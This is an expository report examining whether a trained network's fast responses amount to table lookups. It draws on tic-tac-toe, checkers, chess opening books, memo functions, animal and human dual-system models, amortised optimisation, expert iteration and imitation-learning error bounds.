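# Are a neural network's fast responses table lookups? What a learned policy does in a state it never saw

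## The argument that fast responses are table lookups

The table-lookup view is that a trained neural network's fast responses are stored answers, which it retrieves as a program retrieves entries from a table. If this is right, a network in a situation its training never covered has nothing to retrieve, and can do well only by using a slower method to work out the answer on the spot. This prediction matters in practice because people use trained networks in situations that differ from the training data. The view also combines several claims that could be true or false independently.

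### Terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each *state*, or situation in which it has to act. "Turn the heating on below 18 degrees" is a policy whose states are temperatures. For a chess program, the state is the position on the board, and for a language model, it is the prompt, meaning all the text so far. Many policies assign probabilities to actions. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), a paper on learning from reward, uses the standard notation π(a|s) for the probability that the policy π gives to action a in state s. The same notation works for a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Given "The capital of France is", it assigns most of the probability to "Paris".

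A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which does arithmetic on the results of the previous one. A *forward pass* is one run of the input through all the layers. The number of layers is fixed, so the network takes the same number of sequential steps for "2 + 2" as for a hard integral. A *fast response* is the output of one forward pass, with no written reasoning and no outside search program.

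A *hash map* is a table built for quick retrieval. Each entry pairs a key with a value, as a phone book pairs a name with a number. To store an entry, the program runs the key through a fixed formula, the hash function, which gives the address where the entry goes. To look up a key, it runs the same formula, goes straight to that address, and compares the key stored there with the requested one. Suppose the formula adds up the positions of a word's letters in the alphabet and keeps the last digit. "Cat" gives 3 + 1 + 20 = 24, so its entry goes to address 4. A request for "car" gives 22 and leads to address 2, which is empty. A request for "act" also leads to address 4, but the key stored there is "cat", so the program reports that "act" is not in the table. Both requests are *misses*, which are requests for a key the table does not hold. The program returns a value only if the stored key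 exactly matches the requested one, so it detects every miss, and the similarity of "car" to "cat" makes no difference.

In *deliberate search*, a system computes its answer when the question is asked, by generating candidate answers, comparing them and picking one. Chess programs search through a tree of possible moves and replies. Language models can do something similar by writing out a line of reasoning, checking it and backtracking.

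*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use. François Chollet, in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives the example of an image classifier that had no sofas in its training data and labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard. *Generalisation* means giving good answers to inputs outside the training data, which the classifier fails to do with the sofa.

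### The five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A fast response is a stored answer, which the network fetches with a key derived from the state.
2. The key matches only what training stored.
3. A new state therefore has no entry.
4. The system notices the miss.
5. Deliberate search takes over, and the stored entries do not limit what it can find.

No published work appears to make the argument in this form, with the hash map as its model. This report reconstructs the five steps from partial statements, in wording that none of the writers discussed below used. Looser versions are fairly common. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the claim that large language models are "just retrieving things from a massive look-up table", which it lists among the usual dismissals of them.

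Each step of the argument can be false even if the others are true. A pocket calculator answers 4,357 + 8,936 at once without having stored the sum, so speed alone is not evidence of storage. A program that stores its answers can still respond to an input outside its table by returning the nearest entry, however distant. Whether a state counts as new also depends on the lookup key. A tic-tac-toe program that rotates every board to a standard orientation before the lookup will find answers for rotated versions of the boards it stored.

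A hash map lookup shows whether a key is missing, but a neural network computes an output for any input of the right shape, including an image of a leopard-print sofa, so detecting a miss takes an extra mechanism. The search that follows a miss may also rely on the learned responses it should replace. A chess program, for example, can look several moves ahead but use a trained network to judge the positions it reaches. The following sections test each step of the argument.

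### Two tic-tac-toe players

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah imagines two tic-tac-toe players in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 post about what it means for a system to pursue a goal. One player has a table that lists a move for every board, and the other works out each move with the minimax algorithm.

Minimax assumes that both sides play as well as they can. Score a finished game +1 if X has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if O has won. The value V of any unfinished board s then follows from the boards s′ that one more move can produce:

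- V(s) = the largest V(s′), if X is to move;
- V(s) = the smallest V(s′), if O is to move.

The algorithm follows every line of play to its end, carries the scores back up by this rule, and picks a move with the best value for the player whose turn it is. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for both this search and the table. Each of the nine squares has three possible contents, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and only 5,478 can arise in play. Shah called the table "giant" in the post but later wrote in the comments that it is "not that giant".

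Suppose X holds the top-left and top-middle squares, O holds the middle-left and the centre, and X is to move. The table lists top-right, which completes the row and wins. Minimax finds the same move. If someone used minimax to fill in the table, the two players will agree on every board, and an observer can't tell them apart however many ordinary games they watch.

If the rule is reversed so that three in a row loses, the table still gives top-right, and X loses immediately. Minimax, rerun with the new scores, rules out that square. It also rules out middle-right, which would let O force X to complete the top row later, and returns one of the three bottom squares, each of which holds the draw. Shah concludes that the minimax player remains optimal while the table player "will lose against any opponent with half a brain".

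The example supports the contrast between stored answers and search, but it does not quite illustrate the five steps, because the table player's lookup never misses. The table has an entry for every board, but its key does not include the rule, so the lookup returns an outdated answer with no sign that anything is wrong. If the table had listed pairs of board and rule, the new rule would have produced a miss on every board, and the program could have raised an alarm.

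The minimax player's success is also conditional, because search improves on the stored answers only if it has the correct goal. Shah specifies that the player looks at the state *and the rules*. If nobody had told it about the reversal, it would take the top-right square, just as the table does.

A commenter added that something goal-directed must have gone into building the table. Shah agreed, and said that the finished system need not contain the goal. Training a network on answers that a search has already found is a standard technique called amortised optimisation, so a fast response may draw on the results of a great deal of earlier search.

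### Who has held versions of the view

The oldest version of the argument in this report is about people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cached Thoughts* (2007) starts from the slowness of neurons, which mostly fire 10 to 20 times a second and reach about 200 at most. Under neurology's "hundred-step rule", any proposed mental operation must therefore finish within a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. A programmer with hardware this slow would cache wherever possible, storing results and looking them up later instead of computing them again. Yudkowsky calls it a good guess that "the actual majority of human cognition consists of cache lookups".

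That is a guess about most of what brains do. It carries over to networks to some extent, because the largest language models have on the order of a hundred layers and so face a similar limit in each forward pass. The limit rules out long chains of dependent steps, but not computation. For example, a bitonic sorting network, which Ken Batcher published in 1968, puts any 8,192 numbers in order in 91 parallel steps without storing any lists. A limit on sequential steps therefore makes caching attractive but doesn't show that a given quick answer came from a cache.

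Yudkowsky's main illustration also counts against the claim that the system notices a miss, because it shows a stored answer being retrieved when the lookup should have failed. A know-it-all neighbour once told a man that the way to remove a chimney is to knock out the fireplace, wait for the bricks to drop a level, knock those out, and repeat. Years later the man wanted to remove a chimney, remembered the advice and followed it, and it went badly. He had never examined the idea, and nothing prompted him to. In Yudkowsky's account, the brain completes the pattern automatically, and a person who does not realise that the pattern needs correcting does not correct it.

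Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, makes the strongest claim about networks. He argues that a trained network is a curve fitted to data, and that such a curve can only store information. On this view, the network amounts to a database that stops changing when training ends, and a prompt works as an address in it. Whether a language model can solve a problem then has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity", and the model will fail on any sufficiently novel problem, however simple.

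Chollet's best example is a trick question. For some months after its release, ChatGPT told users who asked whether 10 kilos of steel weigh more than one kilo of feathers that they weigh the same. That is the right answer to a similar question, common on the internet, which compares one kilo of each. The mistake is good evidence that the model had stored the answer, and equally good evidence against exact matching, because a hash map with an entry for "one kilo of steel" would have returned nothing for "10 kilos of steel".

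Chollet accepts this, and the theory depends on it. The database is "interpolative": it blends what is stored near the address. Chollet's example of a system that does not generalise at all is a hash map, Python's built-in `dict`. Deep networks "do slightly better" because they can handle inputs that deviate a little from the familiar ones. When an input is too far away, the network breaks down without detecting the problem. Chollet therefore holds the first step in a strong form but replaces the second with a looser one. Chollet also supports the last step, since the chapter credits the first real progress on ARC-AGI to search and further learning at test time.

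The chapter's performance claims, such as that language models without a code tool add multi-digit numbers with about 70% accuracy, describe models up to 2025 and don't show what current models can do. The claim about "familiarity" also can't be tested unless someone measures beforehand how closely a problem resembles the training data. Otherwise, whenever a model solves a new problem, a defender can reply that the problem must have resembled something in that data.

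One experiment provides some evidence against the table-lookup argument. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in sentences with random nonsense strings and asked language models for the meaning. Given "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", a model produced "He dragged a spare chair". An exact-match table would have had no entry for the nonsense sentence. The model may plausibly have stored grammatical patterns instead of sentences, but then what it stored was not the answer itself.

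A more recent version of the view appears in *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, an early-2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post proposes that a language model holds an enormous collection of short procedures, which overlap in the same weights, and that a fast, highly parallel process selects which to run. The output of one procedure can serve as the input of the next. The post offers an "extremely speculative" guess that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion of these procedures.

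The argument changes a good deal if the table can store procedures, because a new state can then still have an entry. A stored procedure for addition, for example, works on numbers that never appeared together in training. One commenter pointed out that shallow circuits, combined freely enough, can produce almost any behaviour, so describing fast responses as table lookups explains rather little. The author concedes that long written reasoning adds many more sequential steps, which may make the lookup picture moot.

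*Pure Planning to Pure Policies and In Between* (2024), which describes a planning algorithm, gives a mild version of the claim that search must take over. It says that planners are typically slow but good at novel problems, while policies are fast but typically generalise poorly. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen makes a much stronger claim in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*. He argues that a system with useful superhuman abilities must have some model of why actions lead to outcomes and must use it to choose its actions, and that there is no other way to succeed when it meets new obstacles.

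In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen defends a related position against an interlocutor, Matt. Gillen describes a spectrum that runs from programs that repeat a memorised sequence of actions to programs that choose every action on the spot by reasoning back from the goal. Programs in between have memorised more abstract patterns, so they can cope with situations that resemble training only in an abstract way. Gillen argues that caching helps least when a program meets new obstacles, and that this is also when it is hardest to tell that a cached result no longer applies.

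Matt replies that AI systems seem to grow more capable by "relying more and more on stuff you've memorised", with the memorised habits combining ever more effectively until the whole system behaves like a planner. The two agree on most of the facts about present systems, but they disagree about whether success against a new obstacle shows that the system is using a different kind of algorithm or only a better set of memorised habits.

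A model can evidently reason at length in writing and still get its answer from something it had stored, so written reasoning has not settled whether answers are lookups. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how a team at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models under surprisingly simple conditions. Such models then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. After that, according to the article, researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found that the models did very well on visual puzzles designed to test reasoning, but did so using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

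## Systems that store answers and search when none is stored

Some systems do work roughly by table lookup. They store results in a table and have a slower method for cases the table does not cover. Programmers have built such systems since the 1950s, and psychologists have proposed similar ones to explain how children add and how rats choose actions. The designs differ in what counts as a match and in how the system chooses between the table and the slower method.

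### Memo functions

The simplest design is the memo function, which the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning* (1968). Someone who often has to find the highest common factor of two numbers could keep a card index of the results, and Michie wanted programming languages to do the same automatically. Each function would have a "rule part", the procedure for computing it, and a "rote part", a table of earlier outputs keyed by the function's input. If an input isn't in the table, the program runs the rule and adds the result.

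Popplestone's (1998) summary of Michie's article reproduces its example, the factorial function, defined by n! = n × (n − 1)! and 0! = 1. Suppose the table holds 5! = 120 and the program needs 7!. To apply the rule, the program looks up 6!, which is missing, and then 5!, which is stored. It then combines the two methods, using the rule to multiply the stored 120 by 6 and then by 7. It returns 5,040 and stores 6! and 7! for next time.

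The programmer attached the table with one line of code, which set a limit of 100 entries and named "=" as the test for a match. With this test, a memo function detects every miss. It then falls back on a rule that can compute the right answer for any input without the table. No program of the time had such a rule for a game like checkers.

### Samuel's checkers program

Michie presented memo functions with Arthur Samuel's earlier checkers program in mind. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two ways the program learned, one of which was to store positions. Samuel called this rote learning, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that programmers would now call it memoization.

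The program normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. It used a formula to score the boards it reached, then carried the scores back by minimax. For rote learning, it also saved every board that came up in play, along with its score from the search. It indexed each entry by the board in a standard form. For example, if White was to move, the program swapped the colours so that one entry served for both sides.

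The program searched three moves ahead and then looked up each board it reached in this table. It used the stored score if there was one and the four-term formula if there was not, so a missing score did not start another search. A stored score already reflected three moves of looking ahead, so a new score based on it reflected six. Once the program had saved that score, a later game could build on it to reach nine. The main benefit was this added depth, since finding a stored score took 2.3 milliseconds and applying the formula took 2.4.

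In checkers, two kings nearly always beat one, so in time the program's table of stored scores would list almost every such board as a win. Every move would then look equally good, and the program might never finish the game. Samuel therefore reduced a score slightly for each move the program looked ahead, which made a nearer win worth more than a distant one.

After many games the table held about 53,000 boards. The program played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that a significant improvement there would take at least 20 times as many boards.

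The other version of the program learned by what Samuel called generalisation. It adjusted the formula, which now had 16 terms from a list of 38, so that a board's score would agree better with the score found by looking further ahead. It stored no boards. This version had nearly the opposite strengths. It soon played a good middle game, but its openings were weak, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

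This is probably because openings recur from game to game and endings involve few pieces, while most middle-game boards are new. The two versions also used different formulas and had different practice, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. Still, it suggests that we could tell whether a system uses stored answers or general rules, without examining its internals, by comparing its performance on states that recur and states that do not.

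Samuel wanted to combine the two methods, but the stored scores depended on the formula. Each time the program changed the formula, the old entries would be out of date, and updating them all was impractical. One of his suggestions was to let the formula settle before storing anything.

Another way to make a table more useful is to let many positions share an entry. Samuel's follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), introduced "signature tables", which do this by using a combination of a few board features as the key. The new method did much better than the old formula, although the program still could not beat checkers masters. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, likewise wanted the table to hold descriptions of types of position, which a program would look up by recognition instead of "point-by-point matching". Such a table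 can cover a board that nobody has seen before, but recognising the type of position then becomes the difficult part.

### Chess opening books

Samuel gave his checkers program no standard openings because he wanted to study learning. Chess programmers have usually supplied them in an opening book, a file of positions from early in the game, each with one or more recommended moves. The program converts the current position into a number, typically 64 bits long, and looks it up in the book. If it finds an entry, it plays a listed move without searching. Otherwise it is "out of book" and begins its ordinary search.

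Opening books fit the five steps better than any other system in this section. The match is exact for practical purposes, the program always detects a miss, and the search does not need the book. The key is the position, not the sequence of moves, so advancing the same two pawns in a different order leads to the same entry. But one irrelevant pawn move by the opponent takes the program out of book, even if the book's recommended move would still be best.

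### Tables that answer for new states

A program can also detect that its table has no entry for a state and respond without searching. *Model-Free Episodic Control* describes a program that learns to play video games this way. For each state s and action a, its table stores Q(s, a), the highest total reward the program has ever obtained after taking a in s. The program raises an entry when a later attempt does better, but never lowers one. This suits games that respond identically every time, but would lead the program to take bad risks in a game of chance. In each state, it picks the action with the highest stored value.

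The key is a list of numbers that summarises the image on the screen. If the table has no entry for a state, the program finds the k stored states whose keys are closest and averages their values:

Q(s, a) = (1/k) × [Q(s₁, a) + … + Q(s_k, a)]

For example, with k = 3 and neighbours worth 10, 12 and 5, the estimate is 9. The researchers used k = 11 for Atari games and k = 50 for three-dimensional mazes. The formula gives all neighbours equal weight and sets no limit on how distant they may be.

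In the Atari games, exact matches made up about 60% of lookups in Q*bert and 50% in Ms. Pac-Man, but only about 10% in Frostbite and River Raid, where the program usually relied on neighbours instead. In all five games it learned faster at first than the neural networks in the comparison, though some of them later overtook it in Q*bert and River Raid. It also performed well in the mazes, where states almost never repeated. A system that stores individual experiences can therefore handle new states, provided that states with similar keys call for similar actions.

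Tan and Motani (2023), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, reversed the usual roles of table and network in a program that moves through a grid towards a door. The fast part is a small neural network that takes the current position and the goal and suggests a direction in one pass. The slow part is a hash table that maps each position the program has visited to the actions it tried there and the positions they led to.

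The table is slow because each lookup gives only the next position, which the program must look up in turn, for up to 20 steps. The program follows 100 such chains in parallel. If any of them reaches the door, it takes the first step of the shortest one that does and ignores the network's suggestion. If none does, it falls back on the network's fast suggestion, with a penalty for actions it has already tried from that square.

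Tan and Motani tested the program on a 10 × 10 grid with a new start and door in every episode and a wall that moved halfway through the test. It reached the door in 92% of 100 episodes, compared with 54% for the best of three standard learning methods. It succeeded in 71% of episodes without the table, 51% without the network, and 22% without either. The program also deleted any entry that a new observation contradicted, so it could adapt to the moved wall immediately. This is a small navigation task, but it shows that a hash map can hold facts about the world from which a search constructs an answer, instead of holding the answers themselves.

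### Retrieving a sum or working it out

Psychologists face a similar question about people, who seem to remember that 2 + 2 is 4 but may have to work out 17 + 26. Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager, in *Strategy Choices in Addition and Subtraction* (1984), modelled how young children choose between remembering and counting. In their model, the problem is the lookup key, and the child has stored a set of possible answers to it, including wrong ones, each with its own strength.

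The child first tries to retrieve the answer to a sum from memory, and answers more strongly linked to that sum are more likely to come up. If the link is stronger than the child's confidence threshold, the child states the answer. Otherwise the child tries again, up to some limit, and then falls back on a slower method such as counting on fingers. Suppose "2 + 2" is linked to 4 with strength 0.8, and "4 + 3" is linked to 7 with strength 0.3 and to 8 with strength 0.2. A child with a threshold of 0.5 will usually remember the answer to the first sum and always count for the second. A less cautious child, with a threshold of 0.15, may answer 8 to the second.

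In this model, a child may have stored an answer, even the right one, and still count because they don't trust it enough to use it. The model fits the finding that four- and five-year-olds usually retrieve the answer to 2 + 2 but count for 4 + 3, and that they count more on the problems that produce more errors. Counting also adds to the store, as in a memo function, because stating an answer strengthens its link to the problem, even if the child miscounted and the answer is wrong.

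Gordon Logan's instance theory of automaticity (1988) has no threshold. Each time a person solves a problem, memory keeps a separate trace of that occasion. When the problem comes up again, all its traces race against the procedure for working out the answer, and whichever finishes first supplies the response. The response time is therefore the smallest of several times:

T = min(T_procedure, T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

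In "alphabet arithmetic", for instance, people decide whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. At first they count through the letters, but after enough practice they remember the answer. Suppose that counting always takes two seconds, and that retrieving any one memory trace takes between one and five seconds, with every time in that range equally likely. Each trace then has a 25% chance of being retrieved before counting finishes. With seven traces, the chance that at least one is retrieved in time rises to 1 − (3/4)⁷, or about 87%.

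This design doesn't need to detect a miss. A new problem has no traces in memory to compete with the procedure, so the procedure supplies the answer. That removes the fourth step of the argument, but the system has to start the slow method every time, even when memory already holds the answer. A language model's fast response has no slower method running alongside it, so the model doesn't get the same benefit automatically.

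### Stored values against tree search

Experiments with rats also examine the choice between stored answers and search. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill of them, and test whether it still presses. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new about the result of pressing. Moderately trained rats press much less once the pellets are unattractive, but extensively trained rats keep pressing.

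Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this with two systems that run side by side. One is a cache, which holds a single number for each action in each state: the estimated probability that the action will eventually lead to a reward. The number carries no information about what the reward is. The other system has learned which state tends to follow each action, and it computes values by searching forward through the resulting tree:

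Q(s, a) = the sum, over possible next states s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × the largest Q(s′, a′)

The value at the end of a branch is the probability of a reward there. If the animal stops wanting the pellet, that value falls, and the next search assigns a lower value to pressing the lever.

Both systems also keep track of how uncertain each estimate is, as a variance. The decision rule is to use the estimate with the smaller variance:

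- Q(s, a) = the tree's estimate, if the tree's variance is smaller than the cache's;
- Q(s, a) = the cache's estimate, otherwise.

The animal then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where β sets how strongly it favours the better option.

Suppose that after moderate training the tree's estimate of the value of pressing is 0.6, with a variance of 0.012, and the cache's estimate is 0.5, with a variance of 0.025. (These numbers are made up, but variances in the simulations were on this scale, from 0 to 0.04.) The tree's estimate is less uncertain, so the rat acts on it. If the rat no longer wants the pellets, the tree's estimate drops to perhaps 0.1, and the rat loses interest in the lever.

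Suppose that after extensive training both systems value pressing at 0.7, with a variance of 0.008 for the tree and 0.005 for the cache. The rat now uses the cache's estimate because its variance is lower. Devaluing the pellets lowers the tree's estimate to 0.1 again but doesn't change the cached value or its variance, so the rat still acts on 0.7. If β is 3 and the only alternative is worth 0.1, the rat presses about 86% of the time. If it used the tree's estimate, it would press 50% of the time.

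How the two systems learn determines the order in which they take control. Both start out equally uncertain. A single observation immediately affects every value the tree computes, but its effect spreads backwards through the cache one step at a time, so the tree is more certain early on. However, each step of search adds some error, while the cache only recalls a stored number. With enough training, the cache becomes more certain than the tree about actions several steps from the reward.

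The model also accounts for two exceptions. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, because their experience is divided between the two actions and the cache stays uncertain. Entering the food tray also remains sensitive to devaluation, because it is only one step from the reward. The evidence for the tray is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues used, the effect was significant only when they pooled several groups of rats.

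In this theory, a new state is one whose cached values are very uncertain, so the animal tends to rely on tree search there instead. But this rule can fail in a familiar state, as it does with the devalued pellets. The rat knows the lever well, and the lever's cached value is precise but wrong, like the values in the tic-tac-toe table after the rule change. Tree search can use only the transitions that the animal has learned, so it has little to search in a completely unfamiliar environment.

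### Other rules for choosing

Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018), review alternatives to the rule Daw and colleagues proposed, and argue that people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. In one experiment, they told participants before each trial whether the rewards would be five times larger than usual. People planned more on the high-stakes trials, but only in a version of the task where planning earned more. Larger rewards do not make either system's estimates more accurate, so a rule based only on uncertainty does not predict this increase in planning.

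A rule that weighs the benefit of planning against the effort wastes the effort it is meant to save if applying it takes a lot of planning. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain avoids this problem by learning from past results how much reward each method brings in a given task. If so, the decision whether to plan also relies on a stored value, and that value would be based on the least experience when the kind of task is new.

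### Evidence that the systems cooperate

All these rules treat the two systems as competitors, and Daw and colleagues described this as a simplification. They pointed out that programs commonly search part of the way and use stored values for the branches they have not explored, as Samuel's program did. A person who plans two steps ahead would value an action by adding the rewards of those steps to the stored value of the state they lead to.

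Kool and colleagues describe evidence from Keramati and colleagues (2016) that people combined planning with stored values in a three-step task. People's first choices took account of how the second step worked, as a planner's would, but seemed to rely on stored values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on stored values for both. Other experiments suggest that people use habit to select a goal and planning to reach it. A journalist, for example, may seek interviews every day out of habit but still has to plan how to reach each person.

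Search can also update stored values before anyone needs them. In a 2014 experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto, people first learned that action A was better than action B in a starting state. In a separate phase, they learned that the state reached by A was worse than the state reached by B. When they returned to the start, they shifted towards B, although they had never experienced the whole sequence and knew that only the first choice would now earn rewards. A demanding second task during the learning phase reduced the shift, but the same task during the final choices did not. A short rest before the final choices increased it. These results suggest that people had done the planning earlier and were using the stored result.

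In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) found signs that people store answers even for tasks nobody has set them yet. Participants learned to fetch one object in a maze and later had to fetch another that had been nearby. In one experiment, a shortcut cut the best route from 61 steps to 55, but participants still reused part of the old route in a median of 75% of trials. In another, they began moving slightly sooner from a point on a familiar path than from a new place, although the route from the familiar point was longer (56 steps against 44). Someone who planned both routes on the spot should have needed more time for the longer one.

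These results come from simple tasks, and Kool and colleagues leave open whether people use the different forms of cooperation together or switch between them. Still, the results weaken the idea that people have no stored answers to use in a new task. The participants in the maze had never fetched the second object, yet they seem to have already stored part of the answer.

### Where the miss signal comes from

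In the machines, a programmer wrote the test that detects a miss: "=" in the memo function, a comparison of keys in the opening book, a completed path to the door in Tan and Motani's grid. In the theories of human and animal behaviour, researchers proposed a confidence threshold or a comparison of variances to explain the data. Daw and colleagues acknowledged limited evidence about how the brain makes the comparison, though later work found prefrontal cortex activity that tracks how reliable each system has been.

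Developers don't program an ordinary neural network to check whether it has stored an answer. Training might produce such a check anyway, or developers can add one. They may have done so in released AI models that vary how long they reason. Anyone who claims that a particular network switches to search in unfamiliar states has to show what triggers the switch.

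## How answers found by search become fast responses

Michie's memo function stored every answer it worked out in a table. A developer can instead train a neural network on solved problems, and the network then answers similar problems in one forward pass, without a table of answers. This method, called amortised optimisation, can make a fast response as good as the result of a long search.

### Two ways to find the best answer

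Many tasks come down to picking the best option for a situation. Let x be the situation, y a possible answer, and f(y; x) the cost of that answer in that situation. For a robot, x might be the position and speed of each joint, and y the force to apply at each one. *Direct optimisation* searches for the cheapest answer every time a new x comes up:

y*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x)

Here "argmin" means the y that makes f smallest. Amortised optimisation replaces the search with a function ŷ(x; θ), usually a neural network with weights θ. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good answers for situations from a training distribution. Brandon Amos's *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) describes two quantities that training can minimise:

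- the average of ‖y*(x) − ŷ(x; θ)‖², the squared distance from known solutions;
- the average of f(ŷ(x; θ); x), the cost of the function's own answers.

The first requires solved examples, while the second requires only a way to compute the cost. Both are averages over the training distribution, so neither measures what the function does outside it. After training, the function usually produces answers without using f.

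The square root of x, for example, is the positive y that minimises (y² − x)². A direct method starts from a guess for y and repeatedly replaces it with the average of y and x/y. For x = 6.25 and a first guess of 1, it produces 3.63, 2.67, 2.51 and then 2.50, which is correct.

An amortised method might fit a straight line to three solved cases, the square roots of 1, 4 and 9. The line with the smallest squared error is ŷ(x) = 0.857 + 0.245x. For 4, one of the solved cases, it gives 1.84 instead of 2. For 6.25, a new input, it gives 2.39. For 100, also new, it gives about 25 instead of 10, with no sign of an error. A hash map holding the same three cases would return exactly 2 for 4 and report a miss for the other two numbers. A function with more adjustable weights could fit all three cases exactly, but it would still compute an output for every other x.

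### The cost of a fast answer

Training a network takes a long time, but it speeds up every later answer. Spreading the training time over those answers is called amortisation. Amos measured the time saved by a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into short descriptions. An ordinary optimiser took 8 seconds to find good descriptions for a batch of 1,024 images, and the network took 0.4 milliseconds to find equally good ones. If training such a network took a hypothetical 100 hours, the time saved would make up for it after about 45,000 batches.

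The *amortisation gap* is the loss from using the function in place of the solver, f(ŷ(x; θ); x) − f(y*(x); x). For the square root of 6.25, f is zero at the solver's answer and about 0.3 at the line's, so the gap is about 0.3.

In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) examined the gap in policies that control simulated robots. The policy networks often missed the best action for a state, but this only slightly affected how well the finished policies performed. It did more harm during training, because it kept the robots from trying some of the most valuable actions.

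A second drawback is that an ordinary policy network can't adapt to a new objective, because it doesn't use the objective when it acts. The tic-tac-toe table had the same problem after the rules changed. Marino and colleagues addressed both drawbacks with a network that makes an estimate, receives information about how the objective changes near that estimate, and revises the estimate several times.

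Such hybrids keep much of the speed. In the square-root example, one averaging step improves the line's answer of 2.39 to 2.503, while three steps from a first guess of 1 give a less accurate 2.506.

### Expert iteration

Training on solutions requires something that can find them. In expert iteration, a search program finds them, and the network it trains makes the next search better. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and the company DeepMind independently developed a version for its Go program AlphaGo Zero. One round has four steps:

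1. The current network plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. In each position, a tree search guided by the network looks for a better move than the network's own first choice.
3. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the search's result from the position alone.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round.

Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. They used a 9 × 9 board. Their search simulated 10,000 continuations from each position, concentrating on the moves that were doing well. They then trained the network to predict the share of simulations that began with each move. If 7,000 of the 10,000 began with a certain move, the network learned to give that move a probability of 0.7.

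These targets worked better than the chosen move alone. Both networks failed to predict the search's move in 47 to 48% of positions, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning roughly 57% of games against the other. When the search had found two moves almost equally good, a network trained on shares lost little by preferring the one the search didn't choose.

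After training on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. It chose each move in one forward pass, while the search ran 10,000 simulations per move. Exact recall cannot explain most of this play, because each of the 81 cells can be empty or hold either colour, which allows up to 3⁸¹, or about 4 × 10³⁸, arrangements. The network could still have been matching positions to similar ones from its training, a possibility that researchers have examined more closely in chess.

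The network then guided the search through a bonus added to each move's score:

100 × π(a|s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

Here π(a|s) is the network's probability for the move, and n(s, a) is the number of simulations that have already tried it. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.5, the bonus starts at 50 and falls to 0.5 after 99 simulations. The network's probabilities therefore determine which moves the search tries first, but the simulation results can outweigh them later.

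With this bonus, the search won 97% of games against the unguided version. Doubling the simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%. Later networks comfortably beat earlier versions of the guided search. The final search program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the leading Hex program, when each used 10,000 simulations per move.

In expert iteration, search runs on every training position, whether or not the network already plays it well, and what the search finds later becomes the network's fast responses. The search also depends on those responses to choose which moves to examine. In the table-lookup argument, by contrast, search takes over when a stored answer is missing.

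### How a policy's own mistakes lead to new states

The positions in step 1 come from the network's own games so that it trains on states its own moves lead to. In plain imitation, also called behavioural cloning, developers record an expert and train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But the policy's actions affect which states come next, so one mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited.

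*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator sometimes ran right up to an obstacle and got stuck, because no training example showed what to do from there. Further demonstrations did not help, because the expert never got stuck.

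The damage can grow quickly with the length of the task. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert in a state from the expert's own runs, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost at most 1. At each of the T steps, the policy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may lead to unfamiliar states in which it fails at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

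T × ε × T = εT²

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. A policy that is right 99% of the time on the expert's states could, in the worst case, make a mistake at every step.

A copying task shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output is the same digit, 0 or 1, repeated 100 times, and a program learns to predict each digit from the one before. The previous digit was always correct in training, so copying it is a perfect rule. In use, the program reads its own last output, and it slips 1% of the time. After a slip it copies the wrong digit until it slips again. The expected number of wrong digits is

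T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

which comes to about 29 out of 100. If someone corrected the previous digit each time, the program would average one mistake.

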